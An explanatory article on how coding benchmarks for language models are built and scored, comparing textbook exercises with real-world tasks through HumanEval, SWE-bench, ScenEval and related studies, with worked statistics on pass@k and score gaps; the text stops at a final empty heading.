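# Textbook and Real-World Programming Tasks as Tests of Language Models, and Why Their Scores Differ

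## How a coding benchmark turns tasks into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, write software. Some tasks are textbook tasks, which someone wrote to teach or test programming, and others are real-world tasks, which arose because someone needed working code. A model can pass most tasks of one kind and far fewer of the other. This difference matters because AI companies promote new models with benchmark scores and, as Ganhotra observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), other companies use the same scores to decide which coding tools to buy.

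### From statement to verdict

HumanEval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021, consists of short programming tasks. In one task, the model receives the opening line of a function in the programming language Python and an instruction to add up all the odd numbers in even positions in a list. It also receives three examples, one of which gives 12 as the right answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 (Python counts positions from zero). This text is the task's specification, meaning everything the model is told about what the code must do. The model writes the rest of the function, and another program then runs it on a series of inputs and compares each output with the expected value. These checks are called hidden tests because the model does not see them while it works. The model passes the task only if every output is right.

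A model can fail this task by misreading one detail. Python counts positions from zero, so the even positions in the example hold 5 and 7, which add up to 12. A function that counted from one would look at 8 and 1, discard the 8 because it is even, and return 1. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code, had a 0.17 probability of passing this task in a single attempt. The probability was 0.9 for a task that required adding one to every number in a list, and 0.005 for one that required undoing a simple scrambling of text. Because generated code may be faulty or even harmful, the tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevented the code from altering the host machine or reaching the network.

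Many earlier evaluations did not run the model's code. They compared its text with a reference solution, the human-written answer that comes with a task. However, two programs can do the same job with very different code, and two nearly identical programs can behave differently. Chen and colleagues checked this with BLEU, a measure of word overlap borrowed from machine translation, and found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Running the code against tests avoids this problem, but a program still passes if it fails only on inputs that the tests don't include. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task, and HumanEval+, a later version of the same tasks, has about 775.

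Coding benchmarks most often score answers by whether they pass tests. In *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that only 38.2% used this method, while 28.7% checked whether answers exactly matched the expected ones.

### One attempt or many

The pass rate is the share of tasks on which a model's code passes all the tests. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the pass rate when the model gets one attempt per task, and pass@k is the pass rate when it gets k attempts and only one has to succeed.

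The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make exactly k attempts at each task and note whether any of them passed. Chen and colleagues found the result too noisy. They instead drew a larger number of attempts, n, counted the c correct ones, and calculated how often a random choice of k attempts out of the n would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts the possible choices of k attempts, and the numerator counts those that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance of drawing only failures, and one minus the fraction is the chance of drawing at least one success. The benchmark's score is the average of this second value over all its tasks. Chen and colleagues used n = 200, with k up to 100.

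Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of correct attempts. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating 0.30 as the true chance of success and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.83, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

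Models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@100 scores. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both scores are 0.5. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass@1 is also 0.5, but its pass@100 is almost 1. Codex was closer to the second pattern, solving 28.8% of HumanEval tasks with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

The second figure overstates how useful the model is in practice, because somebody still has to pick the good attempt out of the hundred. Chen and colleagues measured this gap with a variant of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the tasks with a single attempt. With a hundred attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the hidden tests to choose one, and 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, a method that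 needs no tests. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) add in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* that people normally read the answer, reword the request and try again, rather than running a model several times on the same request. Pass@k does not capture this rewording, even when k is 1, but pass@1 is closer to ordinary use.

A score from a single run also depends partly on luck. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, a difference of two percentage points between models is about three tasks, and a second run could reverse it. Cao and colleagues found that about two thirds of benchmark evaluations were run only once.

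### Where the tasks come from

Paul and colleagues list nine sources of programming tasks. The table gives an example of each source where their review or their later benchmark, ScenEval, provides one.

| Source | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | R-benchmark | 351 programs in the language R |
| Tutorial sites | ScenEval (in part) | 1,058 Java exercises from the site W3Resource |
| Specialists who write tasks to order | HumanEval | 164 Python functions |
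| Crowd workers | MBPP | 974 short Python functions |
| Coding-contest and challenge sites | APPS | 10,000 Python programs |
| Programmers' forums | DS-1000 | 1,000 data-science problems from Stack Overflow |
| Code repositories | CoderEval | 230 Python functions and 230 Java methods from GitHub |
| Freelance sites such as Upwork | none in the review | paid development jobs |
| Earlier datasets | HumanEval+ | HumanEval's tasks with more tests |

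Most of these benchmarks draw their tasks from a single source, which makes it hard to isolate the source's effect on the score. Switching benchmarks usually also changes the programming language, the length of the answer and the number of tests. HumanEval and SWE-bench, which are at opposite ends of the range, show how much can change at once.

OpenAI's researchers wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public host of software projects, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories held answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Writing new problems was a way to avoid contamination, which is the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Each HumanEval problem consists of a function's opening line, a short description, a reference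 solution and tests. The problems require reading comprehension, simple mathematics and basic algorithms, and some resemble easy job interview questions. All are self-contained, meaning they can be solved with only the programming language and its standard library.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from work that programmers had already done. A software project's files and their history are kept in a repository. Users report bugs and request features by writing issues. A programmer who has a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers accept (merge) or send back. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each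 change and discarded cases that would not install or run properly, or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the repair. In one issue from the web framework Django, the login code queries the database even when there is no username to look up. The programmer's repair is two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. Those lines are easy to write, but the model must first find where they belong. The average repository in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The average reference solution is larger than the one for this Django issue and changes 33 lines in one or two files.

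The benchmark runs two sets of hidden tests on the model's change. Tests in the first set failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check whether the model has resolved the issue. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the repair, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. The median task has 51 tests in this second set. The model's change must pass every test in both sets, but it need not resemble the human repair.

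In the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the issues. The models of 2023 could not take in a whole repository, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to choose which files to show them. Even when given exactly the files that the human programmer had edited, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%. Today's tests mostly use coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on it had risen to 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it.

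### What "real-world" covers

SWE-bench made the resolved issue the standard example of a real-world task, but researchers also use "real-world" for other kinds of task. The "real-world questions" in Paul, Zhu and Bayley's *ScenEval* (2024) are 10,500 questions about Java from the forum Stack Overflow, kept in their original wording. A forum question often concerns a few lines of code separated from their project, whereas an issue makes sense only alongside its project's code. A third kind of real-world task is a user's request to a coding agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, whose makers took tasks from sessions with their own coding assistant, checked that the tests were relevant to each task, and kept only tasks that gave stable results over repeated runs.

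Several newer benchmarks combine a real project with a request that nobody had made. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined the nine coding benchmarks that appear in the release reports of three recent models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. None of the nine is a set of textbook exercises. Three belong to the SWE-bench family and take their tasks from existing projects. DeepSWE's 113 tasks cover 91 active open-source repositories, but people wrote them from scratch for the benchmark. For Vibe Code Bench, which tests whether a model can build a complete web application, a language model drafted the specifications and people revised them. Such tasks may be realistic in size and setting, but they lack the history of a real request, including whatever its author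 forgot to mention or took for granted.

The "real-world" tasks may be forum questions in one study and repository issues in another, so there is no reason to expect the difference between "textbook" and "real-world" scores to be the same in both.

### Level, ranking and prediction

People ask at least three questions about a benchmark score: how high it is, how it ranks one model against others, and whether it predicts useful work. Evidence on one question does not settle the others.

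A score depends on the tasks as much as on the model. A score gap, the difference in percentage points between one model's pass rates on two sets of tasks, can be large simply because one set is harder. Harder tasks may or may not change how models rank, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contains examples of both. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, replaced its benchmark with a harder version whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The benchmark gives each solution a weighted mark for meeting a list of criteria, or zero if it fails an essential one, so its scores are not pass rates. All six models compared scored lower on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% but stayed first. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and went from third place to last, while the other five models kept their order relative to one another. The distance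 between the top and bottom models grew from 7.6 points to 21.6.

Rankings are even less dependable when the kind of task changes. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) found that model rankings on SWE-bench often failed to carry over to other tasks, even within the same repository. They use the term "meaning gap" for the difference between what a benchmark measures and the general ability people read into it. They tested fairly small open models, several of them specially trained for SWE-bench, and they accept that a large and consistent lead on a benchmark is often a reasonable sign of a stronger model.

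A coding benchmark's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast useful work, which can only be tested with evidence from outside the benchmark. Berndt and colleagues point out that success at writing code to a given description does not establish that a model can work out what users need, design a system, review other people's code or maintain it. Some outside evidence comes from pull requests that coding agents submitted to public projects. Citing studies of 456,000 of these, *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) compares acceptance rates of 35–64% with headline scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is suggestive, but the difference between the figures is not a reliable measure because the pull requests involved different tasks and maintainers reject working code for many reasons, including that they never wanted the change.

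## How textbook exercises differ from programming tasks found in practice

Some differences between textbook and real-world tasks are visible before any model attempts the tasks. Two fairly small examples, a Java class from a textbook and a Python class from a working project, illustrate most of these differences. A class is a unit of code that groups data with the functions that work on it, called methods.

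### A circle and a subdomain

The textbook task comes from Y. Daniel Liang's *Introduction to Java Programming*, one of four textbooks that supplied 1,306 exercises for ScenEval, the Java benchmark by Paul and colleagues. The solver must write a class called ComparableCircle, which extends a Circle class so that a program can rank circles by size. Its comparison method must return a negative number if the current circle's area is smaller than the other's, zero if the areas are equal, and a positive number if it is larger. Its equality method must be consistent with the comparison method. The solver must also write a test class that finds the larger of two circles.

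The instructions name the Java features to use and give the comparison rule in full. The solver still has to decide or know a few things without help from the text:

- whether to write the Circle class or assume that it exists
- whether a circle should store its radius or its diameter
- what to call the methods that return the area and circumference
- that a Java class with its own equality method should also have a matching hashCode method, which some of Java's collections use to look up objects

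If a person marks the work, the first three are free choices, because no other program uses the class. The hashCode rule is general knowledge about Java.

The real-world task is SubdomainMiddleware, a class from django-codenerix, a project that uses the web framework Django. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) uses the class to illustrate its benchmark, RealClassEval, which contains 400 Python classes from public repositories. Middleware is code that handles each request to a website before it reaches the main program. This class works out which subdomain a visitor asked for, such as "shop" in shop.example.com.

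For each task in RealClassEval, the researchers remove the code inside the class. The model sees only the names of the class and its methods, the inputs they take, and the short descriptions that the original programmer wrote. According to these descriptions, one method of SubdomainMiddleware returns the domain that identifies the subdomain part, and the other adds a subdomain to the request. In the original code, the first method is a single line that calls get_domain, a function from elsewhere in the project. Neither description mentions get_domain. To reproduce the class, a solver would need to know:

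- that get_domain exists, where to find it, and how it determines the site's domain
- that the address in a request may end in a port number, as in shop.example.com:8000, which is not part of the domain
- that capital letters should make no difference
- what to record when the address has no subdomain
- which version of Django the project uses

A good web programmer might think of the port number and the capital letters, but could learn about get_domain only from the project. The same class name, method names and descriptions appear in *subdomains.middleware*, a documentation page for the public Django add-on django-subdomains. Some requirements are outside the code. The add-on's setup instructions require the owner to identify the site in the project's settings and to make sure that Django's record of the site has the right domain name.

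### Six differences that can move a pass rate

The two classes differ first in how much they depend on other code. ComparableCircle needs one other class, which the solver can write, while SubdomainMiddleware needs a function that the solver cannot see. Rahman and colleagues measured this dependence as class coupling, roughly the number of other classes that a class relies on, which averaged 3.8 for the 200 classes from older repositories and 5.5 for the 200 from newer ones. They left out classes with complex dependencies, so coupling may be higher in ordinary project code. A model that cannot see the other code has to guess its names and behaviour, which lowers the model's pass rate. If the code is visible, it can make the task easier. *DevBench* (Golnari, Kumarappan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model adds a transfer method to a bank account class and can call the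 existing withdrawal method instead of writing that logic again.

Textbook tasks usually have more complete specifications. An exercise has to tell students what to do, whereas the descriptions in SubdomainMiddleware were notes for people who could also read the code. Missing details do little harm if the tests accept any reasonable choice, but they lower the pass rate if the tests accept only one. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) found many cases where the tests accepted only one choice in BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 difficult tasks that use outside libraries. One task required going through the addresses in a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two reserved addresses, as Python programmers conventionally do, and failed, while Llama 3.3 70B went through every address and passed. Of the six models in the study, Llama had the most failures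 on HumanEval and MBPP but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard, partly because it followed vague instructions literally. Gaps in a specification can therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores.

The amount of surrounding code also varies widely. A HumanEval function stands alone, while a SWE-bench task comes with a whole repository. DevBench is much closer to HumanEval, with tasks that average 65 lines, of which the model writes about six. In a large project, the model has more code to search and more that it can break, and both lower the pass rate. But nearby code can also help, as in one group of DevBench tasks where the model sees two or three examples of a pattern and has to continue it.

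Real-world tasks often require outside libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises* (Barbero Jiménez, 2024) reviews the results of ODEX, a benchmark of 945 requests from Stack Overflow that involve 79 Python libraries. Two leading models of the time passed about half the tasks that used popular libraries. They passed fewer than 10% of those that used matplotlib, a charting library, or TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Both are also popular, but complicated to use.

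Libraries also change over time. The documentation for another release of the Django add-on subdomains lists an extra input for SubdomainMiddleware, get_response, which current versions of Django pass to every middleware class. Code written for the wrong version can be sensible and still fail to run. Access to a library's code does not remove the problem. *KOCO-BENCH* (2026) asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to produce a complete project with VeRL, a framework for training language models, and supplied the framework as reference material. Most failures came from code that was valid Python but conflicted with how the framework behaves when it runs. The researchers examined these failures by hand and did not calculate a pass rate, so this is evidence that such conflicts cause failures, but not of how often they do.

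Textbooks and projects also have different standards for finished work. The circle exercise is complete when the class follows the comparison rule and the test class finds the larger circle. ScenEval's entry for the exercise contains two reference solutions, one from the textbook and one from a tutorial site, but no ready-made tests. A project's maintainers would also want SubdomainMiddleware to work with the rest of the website and to be easy to maintain. RealClassEval replaces their judgement with tests that a program called Pynguin generated from the original classes. These tests can lower scores by requiring details that the descriptions omit, such as the exact type of a result, or raise them by missing errors. On average, the tests for the real classes covered only 58.7% of the branches (the alternative routes a program can take).

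Lastly, answers to textbook exercises are more often public, because many people solve the same exercise and some publish their solutions. Barbero Jiménez tested GPT-4o mini on exercises in eight programming languages from the practice site Codewars and found that it did better on those that had been online longer. According to a rough statistical breakdown, leaked solutions accounted for 37.4% of the model's performance and the difficulty of the exercises for 46.6%.

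Code from real projects can also be public, as SubdomainMiddleware shows, but a similar public answer may be wrong for the task. *Subdomain Middleware* (xhenxhe, 2008), posted on a site for sharing Django code, presents another class with the same name. It splits the address at the dots and, if there are more than two parts, takes the first as the subdomain unless it is "www". It would therefore treat "example" as the subdomain of example.co.uk. The version in django-codenerix compares the address with the site's known domain, so it would find no subdomain there. Public answers tend to raise the pass rate on standard exercises, but a model that recalled the 2008 class for this task would probably fail.

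### Which programming concepts the exercises cover

Comparing whole benchmarks with whole projects shows whether such differences are typical. In *Assessing and Improving the Representativeness of Code Generation Benchmarks Using Knowledge Units*, Ahasanuzzaman, Adams and colleagues (2026) divided Python into 20 concepts, such as loops, file handling and networking. They counted how often each concept occurred in the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP, and in 7,573 files from 30 working projects. They used GPT-4o mini to draft the list of concepts, then edited it and checked it against professional Python exams. They also used the model to do the counting, and it was 93% accurate on a sample they had labelled by hand.

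The projects used all 20 concepts, while HumanEval and MBPP both used only the same ten. The table shows some of the concepts as shares of all counted uses.

| Concept | HumanEval | MBPP | 30 projects (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, such as plus and "greater than" | 40.21% | 36.89% | 29.06% |
| Variables | 26.30% | 26.35% | 21.89% |
| Classes and objects | 0% | 0% | 8.17% |
| Exception handling (responding to errors) | 0.10% | 0.02% | 4.02% |
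| Networking | 0% | 0% | 1.26% |
| File handling | 0% | 0% | 0.89% |
| Databases | 0% | 0% | 0.43% |
| Concurrency (doing several things at once) | 0% | 0% | 0.41% |

The ten missing concepts make up only about 13% of the uses in the projects, so the benchmarks include most of what the projects' code consists of. However, a single mistake with a file or a database can make a whole program fail, so their effect on a pass rate could be much larger than 13%. Classes are missing from these two benchmarks but not from textbooks in general, since ComparableCircle is an exercise in writing classes.

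To test whether the missing concepts matter, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues used a language model to write 440 new tasks based on files from the projects. The tasks covered the ten missing concepts and exception handling. Adding them to the benchmarks lowered the scores of seven models by 12.5% to 44.8%, depending on the model and the number of attempts. The unfamiliar concepts may not account for the whole drop, because the new tasks may also have been longer, vaguer or harder in other ways.

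In an earlier study, *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024), five postgraduate students examined all 164 HumanEval tasks and 164 tasks from MBPP, and chose from 38 concepts the one most important for solving each. Five concepts, including mathematics and basic data structures, accounted for 72.1% of the HumanEval tasks and 77.3% of the MBPP tasks. The students rated 84.8% of the HumanEval tasks and 89.6% of the MBPP tasks as easy. They rated one HumanEval task and no MBPP tasks as hard.

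Yadav and colleagues took their list of concepts from sites where people practise for contests and job interviews. The list includes specialised algorithms that many working programmers rarely write, such as one for finding the maximum flow through a network. Their results therefore show that HumanEval and MBPP cover little of what exercises can cover, which is a separate problem from being unlike real projects. Both studies found no tasks about classes and objects, although they used different lists and methods.

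A benchmark built from real tasks can still cover few subjects. In *FullStack Bench*, ByteDance's Seed Foundation Code Team (2024) used a language model to sort 500,000 Stack Overflow questions by subject. Eleven subjects, including web development, databases and operating systems, accounted for 88.1% of the questions. DS-1000 also takes its tasks from Stack Overflow, but more than 95% of them are in data analysis and machine learning.

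### What records of developers' use add

Concept counts describe finished code. Golnari and colleagues, researchers at Microsoft and the California Institute of Technology, instead started with more than a billion records of programmers at work. The records came from code completion tools, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. Each record included the code before and after the cursor, the suggestion, and whether the programmer accepted, rejected or edited it. They sampled these records, looked for common situations and failures, and defined six categories of task. The table gives the categories and the pass@1 of Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the nine models they tested.

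| Category | What the model has to do | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| API usage | Call a library's functions correctly | 87.5% |
| Code purpose | Infer what the code is for and add to it, as in the bank account task | 86.5% |
| Code and natural language | Write code from a description, or a description from code | 78.9% |
| Low context | Continue a program when only 10–20 lines are available | 90.3% |
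| Pattern matching | Continue a pattern that the code has already established | 81.0% |
| Syntax completion | Complete complicated nested structures | 84.7% |

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had GPT-4o write imitations rather than put anyone's code into the benchmark, and two reviewers checked each one. The final benchmark has 1,800 tasks in six programming languages. When asked for realistic tasks, GPT-4o often produced something closer to a textbook exercise. Of the drafts that the reviewers rejected, 32% were oversimplified or "textbook-perfect", 28% were less complex than the recorded cases, 23% ignored common errors or unusual inputs, and 17% did not fit their category.

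DevBench is better evidence of the kinds of help programmers want than of how hard their average request is. It includes only situations that were both common and challenging, which leaves out much of the easiest work. The records also come from completion tools, so they cover writing a few lines at a time, not the longer jobs people now give to coding agents.

### When the exercise is harder

Much everyday programming is routine, and a textbook or contest problem can be harder than a practical one. In one DevBench task, the model completes a function that downloads a web page. The surrounding code sets up and closes the connection, so the model only has to write the single line that requests the page. Writing this line requires knowing the library but not inventing a method. Six of the nine models did best on DevBench's low-context tasks, which mostly involve standard ways of doing things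 in a given language. Practical answers can also be short. In Golnari and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, answers average 3.8 lines for DS-1000's forum questions and 11.5 for HumanEval.

Exercises can be as difficult as their authors like. Yadav and colleagues wrote 185 of their own, based on problems from two practice sites, which had rated 80% of those problems medium or hard. They also disguised familiar problems. For example, they turned the task of finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter into one of finding the longest stretch without a repeated brand in a row of cars at a show. GPT-4, the best model they tested, had a pass@1 of 12.4%. It is an old model, and the disguises as well as the algorithms may have lowered its score, but none of the tasks required knowledge of an existing project.

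A model can fail more often on tasks that need simpler code. Sharifloo and colleagues compared BigCodeBench-Hard with LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The contest solutions were longer, averaging 29.5 lines against 15.9, and had about twice as many possible paths through the code. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 failed 31% of the contest problems and 74% of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks. The 74% figure is not typical of practical work, because BigCodeBench-Hard contains only the hardest tasks from a larger set. Models failed more often on contest problems with more complex solutions, but complexity explained little about their failures on BigCodeBench-Hard. Many of those failures came from vague instructions combined with strict tests, such as tests that required particular column names in an output file when the instructions had not given them.

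## A comparison by source within one benchmark

A model's scores on HumanEval and SWE-bench can differ for many reasons, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of where the tasks came from. ScenEval, the Java benchmark by Paul and colleagues, allows a closer comparison because it has textbook exercises and forum questions in the same language and format. The researchers gave both kinds to ChatGPT and scored the answers the same way. ChatGPT's pass@1 was 75.64% on the textbook tasks and 67.07% on the forum questions, a gap of 8.57 percentage points.

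### What went into the two groups

ScenEval contains 12,864 tasks. Of the 1,306 from textbooks, 791 come from Liang's book, the source of the circle exercise. The researchers copied the textbook exercises by hand and left out those that did not ask for code. They also count 1,058 exercises from the tutorial site W3Resource as textbook tasks, because the site presents them as exercises for students and tests its solutions. These make up about 45% of the combined textbook group.

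The other 10,500 tasks are questions from Stack Overflow, some dating back to 2008. A script collected them, and the researchers removed those that did not ask for code. They left the questions and answers unedited to keep them in their natural form. Forum questions outnumber textbook tasks by more than four to one, so a single score for the whole benchmark would mostly reflect performance on the forum questions.

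Each ScenEval task has labels for its source, its topics and the complexity of its reference solution. Users can therefore select, for example, all forum questions since 2010 about multi-threading (running several parts of a program at once). Paul and colleagues used the source label to make the two sets they compared.

### Two sets of tests for each answer

Paul and colleagues generated tests with EvoSuite, a program that looks for inputs to exercise the different parts of a piece of Java code. It runs the code on each input and records the result as the expected output.

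Tests generated from the reference solution can catch omission errors, where the model's code fails to do something it should. They are worse at catching commission errors, where the code does something extra. In their review of benchmarks, Paul and colleagues point out that tests written in advance, which most benchmarks use, have the same weakness, and that the extra behaviour could even be malicious. For ScenEval, they therefore also generated tests from the model's own code and ran them on the reference solution.

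A made-up example shows why the second set helps. Suppose a task asks for a method that turns a mark out of 100 into a grade, and the reference solution returns A for every mark of 70 or more. The model's code does the same but returns A+ for a mark of exactly 100. Tests generated from the reference solution may not include 100, because that solution handles it like any other high mark. Tests generated from the model's code probably will include 100, because that code has a separate branch for it. The expected output for that test is A+, but the reference solution returns A, so the test fails.

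EvoSuite sometimes produces faulty tests, so the researchers removed any test that failed on the code it was generated from. They then ran both sets of tests on both programs. ChatGPT's answer counted as correct only if both programs passed every test.

This rule is strict, but it measures agreement with the reference solution, which is not always the same as correctness. If the task in the example had not listed the possible grades, A+ might be a reasonable choice, but the answer would still fail. An error in the reference solution is worse, because EvoSuite then records the wrong output as the expected one. The filtering keeps the resulting test, since the faulty solution passes it.

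### How often ChatGPT failed, and on what

Paul and colleagues also calculated an average test pass rate, which gives partial credit. For each task they took the share of tests that both programs passed, then averaged these shares over all the tasks. The average was 82.4% for textbook tasks and 74.34% for forum questions. This gap of 8.06 points is about the same size as the gap on the other measure.

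The two measures together also show how far the failed answers were from correct. In the textbook set, fully correct answers account for 75.64 of the 82.4 points, and the 24.36% of tasks that ChatGPT failed account for the other 6.76. Those failed answers therefore passed only about 28% of their tests on average. The same calculation gives about 22% for the forum questions. This means most failed answers did more than miss one unusual input.

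ChatGPT did worst on multi-threading, data structures, lambda expressions (short functions without a name) and streams (Java's tools for processing sequences of data). It also did worse as cyclomatic complexity rose. This measure counts the independent routes through a program, so code with no decisions scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. Paul and colleagues found the same decline within each of the hard topics, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of those topics having more complicated tasks.

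They also compared how complex ChatGPT's code and the reference solutions were. Correct answers were more complex than the reference solution in 61% of cases, and incorrect answers in only 28%. Incorrect answers were more often simpler than the reference solution, possibly because ChatGPT left out cases that the program needed to handle. The sample was small, though. The published percentages fit 61 correct answers and 36 incorrect ones.

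### Whether chance could explain the gap

A different sample of tasks would have given somewhat different pass rates, and the size of this effect depends on how many tasks there were. Paul and colleagues do not report how many they used for the comparison by source. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error on a difference between two pass rates is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

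where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. Suppose there were 500 tasks from each source. With pass rates of 0.7564 and 0.6707, the two products p(1 − p) are 0.184 and 0.221. Their sum divided by 500 is 0.00081, the square root of this is 0.0285, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.056, or 5.6 points. The gap of 8.57 points would then have a 95% range of about 3 to 14 points, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

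The actual number cannot have been 500, because every pass rate on 500 tasks is a multiple of 0.2%, and 75.64% is not. It cannot have been all 2,364 textbook tasks either, because no whole number of passes out of 2,364 rounds to 75.64%. The smallest samples that fit the published figures are 78 textbook tasks with 59 passes and 82 forum questions with 55 passes. Larger samples also fit, including any multiple of these sizes. The table shows how much the answer depends on the sample size.

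| Tasks from each source | 95% margin (points) | Range for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 78 textbook, 82 forum | 13.9 | −5.4 to 22.5 |
| 200 | 8.8 | −0.3 to 17.4 |
| 500 | 5.6 | 3.0 to 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 4.6 to 12.5 |

A negative number means the forum questions were easier. The range excludes zero only if there were at least about 212 tasks from each source. With the smallest samples that fit, the result would be compatible with no gap, or with a gap more than twice the reported size.

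The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Exercises from the same chapter are often similar, and a model that fails one may fail the next for the same reason, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider. A larger sample would narrow the margin but would not correct for differences between the two groups other than their source.

### How the mix of topics can create a gap

One such difference is the mix of topics. If multi-threading comes up more often in forum questions than in textbook questions, ChatGPT will score lower on forum questions even if it handles multi-threading equally well in both. In the invented figures below, most of the gap arises this way.

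| Invented figures | Share of textbook set | Share of forum set | Textbook pass rate | Forum pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic topics | 80% | 60% | 82% | 80% |
| Advanced topics | 20% | 40% | 50% | 48% |
| All topics | 100% | 100% | 75.6% | 67.2% |

The overall gap is 8.4 points, although the gap within each topic is only 2. To divide it up, let a and b be a topic's shares of the textbook and forum sets, and let p and q be the pass rates on that topic's textbook and forum tasks. Then

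gap = Σ (a − b)(p + q)/2 + Σ (p − q)(a + b)/2

where Σ means adding up over all topics. The first sum is the part that comes from the different mix, and the second is the part that remains within topics. Here the mix contributes 0.2 × 81 − 0.2 × 49 = 6.4 points, and the differences within topics contribute 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 2 points.

The same overall scores could arise if both sources had the same mix of topics. If 80% of the tasks in both sets were on basic topics, and the forum pass rates were 73.6% and 41.6%, the overall forum score would still be 67.2%. The whole gap would then lie within topics, meaning that a forum question is harder for the model than an exercise on the same subject, whereas in the first case it is barely harder. A difference in mix can also hide a gap, if the harder source has more of the easy topics.

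ScenEval's labels make this calculation possible, although tasks with several topics would first have to be assigned to one. Paul and colleagues split both of their sets by topic but did not adjust the 8.57-point gap for topic mix. A later random sample of 900 ScenEval tasks, described by Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) in *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, suggests that the mixes differ. Its 600 textbook tasks covered nine topics and its 300 forum questions covered seven, so at least two topics appeared only among the textbook tasks. These counts do not show whether the missing topics were easy or hard, and therefore whether the difference in mix widens or narrows the gap.

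### Forum answers that nobody tested

The sources also differ in the quality of their reference solutions. W3Resource tests its solutions, and textbook solutions come from the books' authors. The only quality control on the Stack Overflow answers was other users' votes and comments. Since ScenEval's tests treat the reference solution as correct, a wrong Stack Overflow answer can make a correct program fail.

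A small share of wrong forum answers could produce the whole gap. Suppose that ChatGPT's true success rate was 75.64% on both kinds of task, that every textbook solution was right, and that a wrong forum answer always caused a correct program to be marked as a failure. If about 11.3% of the forum answers were wrong, the measured pass rate on forum questions would be 0.7564 × 0.887, or about 67.1%. Paul and colleagues do not estimate how many of the answers are wrong, so their results do not rule out this explanation.

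Wrong answers can also occasionally raise a model's score. Stack Overflow is public, so a model trained on a wrong answer might reproduce it and pass. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) show ChatGPT repeating one of HumanEval's errors. Still, untested answers seem more likely to lower the forum score than to raise it, since a wrong answer only helps a program pass if the program contains the same mistake.

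Vague questions can also lower the forum score, because the tests accept only the choices made in the reference solution. This vagueness is a real feature of forum questions, but the asker could clear it up with one more message, and this study allowed only a single attempt with no clarification.

### What a larger sample shows

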